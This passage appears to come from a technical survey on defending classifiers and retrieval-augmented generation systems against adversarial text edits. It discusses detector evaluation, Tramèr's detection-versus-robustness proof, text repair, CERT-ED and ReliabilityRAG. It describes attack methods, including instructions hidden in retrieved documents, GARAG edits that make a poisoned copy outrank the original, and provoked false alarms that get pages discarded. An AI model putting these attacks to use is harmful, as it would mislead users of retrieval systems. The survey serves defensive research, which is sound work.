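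However, low retention isn't proof of a shortcut. If only one dataset contains adversarial typos, removing it will also reduce the weight on misspellings, even though they are a legitimate clue. The leave-one-out test has the same ambiguity, because the omitted dataset may have both an unfamiliar source and an unfamiliar attack. A tester can separate these effects by running every attack on every dataset and including ordinary edits in each. If the detector then scores low on a new dataset with familiar attacks, the source of the text is the likely cause.

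A detector should be tested on both new attacks and new datasets, because neither test replaces the other. Fomin points out that an earlier detector of prompt attacks was tested on new types of attack but on the same datasets as in training. With four attacks, four datasets and four target models, leaving out one attack, dataset or model at a time takes 12 training runs. Leaving out one of each together takes 64 runs but is closer to real use, where all three may be new.

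#### A larger test on prompts

David and colleagues used the same method on 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. They tested five probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect malicious requests from a language model's activations. When they split the texts at random into training and test sets, the simplest probe had an AUC of 0.998. On datasets left out of training, the probes' average AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, before the researchers added typos. These averages cover the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless texts.

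The true positive rate fell much further. At a false positive rate of 1%, the simplest probe caught 97.4% of malicious texts with random splits. On the seven unfamiliar datasets, it caught 38.9% on average, even though David and colleagues set a new threshold for each one. The results ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%.

The lowest figure is unreliable because 99% of the texts in that dataset were malicious. Only about 50 were harmless, and 1% of 50 is half a text. Without that dataset, the average would be 45%, still less than half the average from random splits. The two averages also cover different datasets, so some of the drop may come from the seven being harder.

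The probes' scores also shifted between datasets. Suppose harmless texts score about 0.1 in one collection and 0.5 in another, while malicious ones score 0.3 and 0.7. The detector ranks the texts perfectly within each collection, but no single threshold works for both. If the collections are the same size, combining them lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.75. One of the probes had an average AUC of 0.84 on the separate datasets but only 0.75 on the combined results. The combined figure is more relevant to an operator who screens several collections with one threshold.

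Error bars from random splits do not reveal these problems. The simplest probe's AUC varied by only about 0.0001 between random splits, because each split contained the same sources.

Fomin co-wrote both studies, and they share many datasets, so the larger study isn't an independent confirmation. Neither study measures how much worse a detector of adversarial edits would perform on unfamiliar datasets. But they do show that a detector can have an AUC above 0.99 on familiar datasets and still perform poorly on others.

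#### Changing the target model

A detector that uses the target model's responses can fail when the model changes. Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with a simpler detector, using the same collection of restaurant reviews and the same four attacks for two similar target models. The simpler detector's AUC was about 0.95 when the target was RoBERTa, but only about 0.67 when it was BERT.

Rusert tested more combinations. He ran three detectors against one attack, PWWS, on four collections, with three or four target models each. The detectors were FGWS; WDR, which deletes one word at a time; and UAPAD, a 2023 detector that adds a fixed disturbance to the classifier's input and flags the text if the label changes. Half of the texts were adversarial, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges below are across target models.

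| Accuracy on | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News items | 92.3–94.0% | 88.7–91.5% | 90.8–94.1% |
| Full film reviews | 80.3–88.2% | 82.2–90.5% | 70.0–77.0% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.5–77.1% | 81.8–83.7% | 78.8–81.1% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 64.0–80.8% | 63.0–82.3% | 69.4–83.1% |

Accuracy ranged overall from 55.5% to 94.1%. WDR had both excellent and nearly useless results, even though Rusert trained it separately for each collection. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, its accuracy was 77.1% with RoBERTa as the target but 55.5% with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. A paper that tested WDR only on news would not have shown this.

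Some of the low scores may have more to do with the target model than with the detectors. On SST-2, all three detectors did worst with DistilBERT, another small relative of BERT, which labelled only 55.7% of the untouched reviews correctly when guessing would get about half right. A detector can't learn much from the responses of a classifier that barely beats guessing, so a report should state the target's accuracy on clean text.

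Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms. In Rusert's separate results for untouched texts, the detectors flagged between 7.9% and 51% of them, depending on the collection and the target model. Even at the lowest rate, a million clean documents would produce about 79,000 false alarms.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose people writing in their second language produced 5% of the documents in a collection, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their documents but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is just under 1%, yet about half of all false alarms are on their documents. If the operator removes flagged documents, a RAG system can no longer retrieve that 10% of their work.

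David and colleagues' tests show how much false alarm rates can differ between kinds of text. Each row gives the share of one dataset's harmless texts that the probes flagged after training without that dataset. All five probes used the same fixed threshold.

| Harmless texts | Lowest to highest share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.1–0.5% |
| Customer-support chats | 0.5–2.1% |
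| Creative-writing prompts | 3–11% |
| Work emails from Enron, a former energy company | 13–35% |
| Single requests to use software tools | 0.1–99.8% |
| Longer conversations about using software tools | 97–100% |

The emails are probably the closest of these to what an operator would screen, since people wrote them during ordinary work. The probes flagged at least one in eight of them. On single requests to use software tools, two of the probes made almost no mistakes, while the other three flagged most of the texts. An operator who chose a probe by its average accuracy could easily miss this.

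These groups are sources of text, so the differences don't show how a detector treats people with different backgrounds. To measure that, the tester needs separate samples from at least three groups whose honest writing may look edited:

- Second-language writing should come from people with several first languages and levels of fluency, and the comparison texts should cover the same subjects. Otherwise, a difference in subject could look like a difference between writers.
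- Speakers of a dialect may use spellings and grammar that a detector trained on standard text treats as errors. The tester should collect texts that they wrote themselves, because replacing a few words in standard text would produce something closer to an attack than to a dialect.
- Scanned documents are the easiest to test, because the tester can print clean documents, scan them and run the detector on both versions. If it flags 2 of 3,000 originals and 90 of the scanned copies, scanning accounts for nearly all the false alarms.

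The tester needs enough documents from each group to estimate that group's false positive rate separately. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 documents from the group without a false alarm, and documents from other people don't reduce that number. With only 300 documents, the test can show at most that the rate is below 1%.

The tester should also add adversarial edits to each group's documents and measure the true positive rate. If scanned pages cause frequent false alarms, an operator might raise the threshold for them, but the detector would then miss more attacks on those pages. Adding honest examples from the affected group to the training data may avoid this trade-off. The tester then has to repeat the test with new documents, because the detector may have learned to recognize the added examples.

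### Opponents who know the detector

Detectors score lower when tested against opponents who know how they work. On film reviews, RDE's AUC was 0.920 to 0.947 in such a test, compared with 0.952 to 0.986 in the ordinary one. Opponents can also provoke false alarms. In Rusert's experiment on news items, FGWS's accuracy on texts meant to do this was 34.9%, and a check on the classifier's confidence recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy to 82.6%.

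The check lowered FGWS's accuracy from 96.8% to 88.9% on texts that PWWS had altered to mislead the classifier. Reporting only the improvement would make the check look better than it is.

The drop in RDE's AUC looks small, but AUC doesn't show how many attacks RDE would still catch at a low false positive rate. The result also applies only to attackers with the knowledge and number of attempts allowed in that test. People other than the developers should run such tests, since the developers may again miss weaknesses they missed when building the detector. Human readers should also check that the edited texts keep their original meaning.

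### What a credible report contains

A reader should be able to find all of the following in a report on a detector:

- The rule for calling a document adversarial, the treatment of failed attacks, and the share of edits that human readers found to preserve meaning.
- The threshold, the data used to choose it, and confirmation that the developers fixed it before the final test.
- The true positive rate at a false positive rate low enough for the intended use, with the number of documents behind each rate and a margin of error.
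- The expected number of correct and false flags per million documents, for several assumed shares of adversarial documents.
- False positive rates for whole documents of realistic length, and how often the detector flagged the passage that contained the edit.
- Separate results for every attack, dataset and target model left out of training, including the worst result.
- Each target model's name, version and accuracy on clean text.
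- True and false positive rates for second-language writing, dialects and scanned text, with the size of each sample.
- Results for simple alternatives on the same documents, such as counting misspellings or flagging texts that the classifier is unsure about.
- Results against informed opponents, with a general statement of what they knew and how many attempts they had, and the rate of false alarms that they provoked.
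- The time and cost per document, including human review of the flags.

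## Detecting edits, repairing the text or hardening the model

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting edits is in principle not much easier than building a model that withstands them. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a document, whereas a robust model has to give the right answer anyway. But anyone with a detector reliable against a certain number of edits can build a classifier reliable against half as many.

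### From a detector to a robust classifier

The distance $\mathrm{dist}(x,x')$ is the smallest number of word changes that turn text $x$ into text $x'$. A system $F$ reads a text and either answers or rejects the text as edited. $F$ is reliable against 4 edits to an original text $x$ if it accepts $x$ and answers correctly, and if for every text $x'$ with $\mathrm{dist}(x,x') \le 4$ it either gives the same correct answer or rejects $x'$.

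Now build a classifier $G$ that always answers. When it receives a possibly edited text $\hat{x}$, it does the following:

1. Run $F$ on $\hat{x}$. If $F$ accepts, give its answer.
2. If $F$ rejects, try the texts within 2 edits of $\hat{x}$ until $F$ accepts one, and give the answer for that text.
3. If $F$ rejects them all, guess.

$G$ is right whenever the attacker made at most 2 edits. If $F$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the answer is correct because $\hat{x}$ is within 4 edits of $x$. If $F$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself is within 2 edits of $\hat{x}$ and $F$ accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted text $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

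$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\leq\mathrm{dist}(x,\hat{x})+\mathrm{dist}(\hat{x},x')\leq2+2=4.$$

Every accepted text within 4 edits of $x$ gets the correct answer, so $G$ answers correctly and never has to guess.

Suppose someone misspells "doctor" and "sessions" on the clinic page and $F$ rejects it. The search might first try a version that restores "doctor" but still has "sesions". If $F$ accepts that version, it must answer "Anna Reyes", because the version is only one edit from the original. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect 4 errors can correct 2.

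The search is what makes $G$ impractical. If a text has 200 words and each has 50 possible replacements, the number of versions with two changed words is

$$\binom{200}{2}\times50^2=19{,}900\times2{,}500\approx49.8\text{ million}.$$

RTD-Guard processed about 70 news items per second in the comparison described earlier. Checking every version of one document at that speed would take over eight days, although the search can stop at the first accepted text. $G$ would have to search about 400 trillion versions to withstand 4 edits instead of 2.

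Conversely, a classifier that is reliable against 2 edits can be used to build a detector that works against 4. The detector flags a text if the classifier gives a different label to any text within 2 edits of it. If an attacker makes 4 edits, some halfway text is 2 edits from both the original and the final version. The classifier labels the halfway text correctly, so if it labels the final version wrongly, the two labels differ and the detector flags the final version. The drawback is that the detector also flags clean texts when the classifier makes mistakes on nearby texts.

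### A check on claims about detectors

Tramèr uses the result to test whether published claims are plausible. If a detector has false positive rate $F_p$ and misses a share $F_n$ of attacks, and the classifier gets a share $e$ of clean texts wrong, then the system handles at least

$$1-(F_p+F_n+e)$$

of the texts correctly. A classifier that is equally good against half the edits should then be possible. Tramèr applied this to 14 detectors for images, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy at a level of distortion where the best known classifier managed 30%. Most of the 14 papers hadn't tested against attackers who adapt to the detector, and other researchers later broke a number of the detectors.

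The same arithmetic works for text. At a false positive rate of 10%, RTD-Guard missed 1.9% of the PWWS attacks on news items. If BERT mislabels 5% of clean items, subtracting the three error rates from 100% shows that the system handles at least 83% of items correctly. If that were true for every possible set of four word changes, there would be a classifier that withstands any two word changes on 83% of news items.

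Proven robustness is much lower. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, could guarantee the right label against any single character edit for 38.8% of news items, and against any two edits for 13.9%. This gap is a good reason to read RTD-Guard's results as applying only to the four attacks Zhu and colleagues tested. It doesn't refute those results, because the guarantees are for small convolutional networks and a model can be more robust than anyone can prove.

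### What the proof leaves open

Tramèr's proof ignores computing time, so a fast detector might exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that this helps much, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness and the main limit seems to be training data. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give some reason for hope in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed tasks with many valid answers where a system that does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attacks that defeat any fixed model of limited size. These tasks are artificial, so the proof doesn't show that extra computation would give the same advantage against typos.

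The reverse argument, which treats two different labels as proof of an error, is harder to apply to generators. Gluch and colleagues point out that it only works when there is one right answer. A generator can give two different answers that are both correct, such as "Anna Reyes" and "Dr Reyes".

The proof also needs a way to measure the distance between texts, and it requires that 4 edits leave the right answer unchanged. One edit can turn "now open" into "not open", so the allowed edits have to exclude such changes. Even small shifts in meaning can add up, as when "saw" becomes "treated" and then "cured".

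Style has no natural distance, because one rewrite can turn the plain clinic page into the chatty one or any other version, and half a rewrite isn't a meaningful quantity. The argument would work without counting edits if there were a perfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing, but no such test exists. With one, $G$ could search all texts with the same meaning for one that $F$ accepts.

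Finally, the proof concerns the worst edits an attacker could find. An operator may be satisfied with a detector that catches the attacks people actually use, such as those from public toolkits, even if a determined expert could get past it. I think this is the best argument for building detectors, and the results on toolkit attacks support it. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors of adversarial images and found that many missed such images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

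### Repairing the text

The alternatives to detection differ in which edits they can handle and how much work they add.

| Defence | Typos | Synonyms | Restyling | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the spelling | Yes, unless the typo makes a real word | No | No | Very little |
| Rewrite the document | Probably | Probably | Probably | One language-model run per document |
| Train on edited text | If the training covers them | If the training covers them | If the training covers it | New training for each model |
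| Delete words at random and vote | A few | A few | No | About 1,000 runs per text |
| Answer from several documents | If most other documents give the right answer | Same | Same | One run per document, plus comparisons |

Repairing the text has the advantage that the user still gets an answer. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) counts a defence as successful only if it restores the correct classification, which flagging an edit doesn't do by itself.

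Spelling correction needs so little compute that an operator could run it on every document, but it does nothing about synonyms and can damage clean text. The corrector that Zhou and colleagues tested on full film reviews marked about 22 unaltered words for every altered one. These would be false alarms in a detector, but a program that applies its own corrections could change "Lind", the name of the clinic's second doctor, to "Kind". Converting accented letters to plain ones, which weakened one attack on RoBERTa, would also damage text in languages where accents distinguish words.

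Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, repair texts by using the attackers' own methods:

1. Two classifiers trained for the same task read the text. The program treats it as suspicious if their labels differ or their probabilities are too far apart.
2. The program makes reworded versions, either by swapping in synonyms or by translating the text into another language and back.
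3. It collects labels for these versions until one label has enough statistical support, and returns a version with that label.

Comparing labels alone would miss many attacks. Depending on the collection and the classifier under attack, 20 to 55% of the texts that fooled one classifier also fooled the other. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with

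$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label $i$. In one example, an attack reworded a positive film review to call the film "a delightful childish trifle". Both classifiers labelled it negative, one with a probability of 0.966 and the other with 0.681. That gives

$$D=0.966\ln\frac{0.966}{0.681}+0.034\ln\frac{0.034}{0.319}\approx0.26,$$

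which exceeded the threshold of 0.11, so the program caught the edit even though the labels agreed.

The method repaired about 80% of the adversarial texts, and the fastest version took about a second per text. The classifiers were small networks of types that predate BERT, so the repair rate is mainly of historical interest.

A current language model could rewrite each whole document in plain prose, as in the rewrite-and-compare detector, and the system would answer from the rewrite alone. The operator could do this once, when a document enters the collection. For a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, the model would read and write a total of two billion tokens, which would cost $2,000 at the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier.

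The errors that rewriting introduces matter more than the money it costs. If the rewriting model changes a fact in one document in a thousand, it damages 1,000 documents in a collection of a million, which may contain only 100 adversarial ones. Rewriting every document therefore makes sense only if the rewrites are extremely faithful, and the operator should keep the originals so that people can check an answer against them.

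Repair may also work less well against attackers who know about it. Gluch and colleagues cite work by Croce and colleagues, who tested defences for image classifiers that process an input before or during classification. Against attackers who adapted, none of these defences did better than ordinary robust models, and all of them made the system slower. A comparable test for rewritten documents would be useful before anyone relies on them.

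### Hardening the model

Developers can also train the model to ignore misleading edits. In adversarial training, a program looks for the most damaging edit to each training text, and the model then learns to answer correctly in spite of it. If $L_\theta(q,d',a)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does at giving the right answer $a$ to question $q$ from document $d'$, the goal is

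$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d'\equiv d}L_\theta(q,d',a)\right].$$

Finding the inner maximum means searching for an attack on every training text, which takes a lot of computation. In practice, the search covers only the kinds of edit the developer thought of. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies found adversarial training typically works well against the attack used in training but less well against others. An operator who uses a company's model through its interface usually can't train it this way.

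Elaborate training may also help stronger models less. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) reports that carefully selected documents and adversarial objectives helped weak models, but that for highly capable ones, training with randomly chosen documents worked as well or better. The research covered noisy retrieved documents rather than edits chosen to mislead, so it doesn't show that strong models need no protection. GPT-5.4 still lost 5 to 15 points to random typos in tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues.

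Giving a model more time to reason is a way to harden it without new training. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments in which this made reasoning models more robust to many attacks, with some exceptions. Typos may be another exception, since they seemed to reduce GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning on than off.

CERT-ED offers a guarantee. It randomly deletes most of the words in a text, typically 80 to 95%, and has a classifier label what remains. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes a vote. The classifier has to be trained on texts with deleted words, or it would label them poorly.

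The guarantee follows from how often the deletions remove the attacker's words. If each word has a probability $p$ of deletion and an attacker has replaced $r$ words, all $r$ are gone with probability $p^r$, and those votes come out exactly as they would have for the original. At most a share $1-p^r$ of the votes can change, and each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. The label is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than

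$$2(1-p^r).$$

With $p=0.9$ and four replaced words, that is 0.69. If 90% of the votes go to one label and 10% to another, the lead is 0.8 and no four replacements can change the result. Five could, because the required lead rises to 0.82. (The 1,000 votes only choose the label. To work out how many edits the label can withstand, the real method uses 4,000 votes and allows for chance in them, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.)

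| Texts | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Edits withstood (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

CERT-ED covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced words, regardless of who made the edits. It works best where many words indicate the same label, as in spam, and lost the most accuracy on film reviews, where a single "not" can matter. It would be useless for looking up facts, because deleting 90% of the clinic page's words would leave about three, and those would rarely identify the first doctor.

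### Answering from several documents

A RAG system usually retrieves more than one document, so it can try to stop any single document from deciding the answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, do this in four steps:

1. The generator answers the question from each document separately.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and decides whether they contradict each other.
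3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The generator answers again, using only that set.

If five pages give the clinic's first doctor as Reyes, Reyes, Lind, Reyes and Lind, the system keeps the first, second and fourth pages. For ten documents, it runs the generator eleven times and makes 45 comparisons. Finding the largest consistent set takes milliseconds for up to 20 documents, even though there are about a million subsets to check.

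With a perfect judge of contradictions, the method removes every bad document if the bad documents are in the minority and each contradicts the good ones. In simulations with an imperfect judge, it tolerated about 3 bad documents out of 10, or 7 out of 20. Shen and colleagues also attacked a real system by hiding instructions in one of ten retrieved documents. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions.

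| Generator | Defence | Clean | First document attacked | Tenth document attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | None | 58.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | None | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |

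The defence barely reduced accuracy on clean documents. RobustRAG, an older method that votes on keywords, resisted the attacks nearly as well with GPT-4o-mini but scored only 60.4% on clean documents. Shen and colleagues got similar results whether the attack used planted false statements or hidden instructions. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, a study of health questions, that adversarial documents did much less damage when helpful ones were also present.

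None of these experiments used typos or synonyms, but the method should still work against them because it uses only the answers and doesn't require detecting the edit. If typos make the generator answer "Paul Lind" from one page, the answers from the other pages can outvote it.

Aggregation can fail when the unedited documents are too few or disagree with each other. There may be only one page about a village clinic, for example. If the system retrieves just that page and an edited copy, the vote is tied and the higher-ranked document wins. GARAG searches for edits that make the copy outrank the original, so the copy would win if the attacker used it. An attacker can also add several edited copies to outvote the original. When honest sources disagree, as on the controversial topics in the ReGENT experiments, the largest set of consistent documents may only reflect the more popular opinion.

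### Responding to a flag

When a detector flags a document, the operator's simplest response is to discard it. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues retrieve more documents than the generator needs, drop the flagged ones and pass on the best of the rest, so a false alarm often does little harm.

Edemacu and colleagues' detector looks for planted false passages, but a false alarm can remove a useful document. A small model answers the question from each document. The detector then counts how often words from the question and answer occur in the document and divides by the number of different words there. By default, it discards documents that score 0.2 or more. If a page consists of the sentence "The first doctor was Anna Reyes" and someone asks who the first doctor was, all six words match, the score is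 1 and the detector discards the page, even though it answers the question directly. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold can remove clean texts and a high one can let adversarial texts through.

Whether to discard depends on how often the flags are right. If a share $P$ of flags is correct, discarding is worthwhile when

$$P\times C_{\text{read}}>(1-P)\times C_{\text{lose}},$$

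where $C_{\text{read}}$ is the cost of letting the generator read an adversarial document and $C_{\text{lose}}$ is the cost of losing a clean one. With ten false flags for every correct one, reading an adversarial document has to be more than ten times as costly as losing a clean one. That may hold for medical advice when other pages cover the same subject, but hardly for the clinic's only page. Discarding also gives attackers a new option, which Dong and colleagues warn about. Someone who can edit a page, but can't make it mislead the model, can still try to get it flagged so that nobody finds it.

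Lowering a flagged document's weight is a gentler option. For large sets of documents, Shen and colleagues repeatedly draw small samples, in which more reliable documents appear more often, and combine the answers. A flag could lower a document's weight in this sampling. If one of ten equally weighted documents is adversarial, a sample of two excludes it 81% of the time, and halving its weight raises this to 90%. False alarms do little damage because a wrongly flagged document still contributes, but the attacker also keeps some influence after a correct flag.

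The system can also repair a flagged document and answer the question again from the repaired version. If the two answers agree, the flag has added only one rewrite and one extra answer, and the user needn't know about it. A false alarm does harm only if the rewrite changes a fact. If the answers disagree, the system can't determine from them which is right, and automatically choosing the repaired version would produce wrong answers when the rewrite introduced errors. It would be better to look for other documents, or show the user both answers with the passages they are based on.

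A person can read the page and check its history to settle cases that the system can't. A false alarm takes up the reviewer's time, and the user may have to wait. The reviewer can also be wrong, and approving an adversarial page may be worse than never flagging it, because colleagues will trust the page more afterwards. Since human review is the slowest and most expensive option, it makes sense to send reviewers only the flagged documents where repairing the text changes the model's answer, starting with those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.
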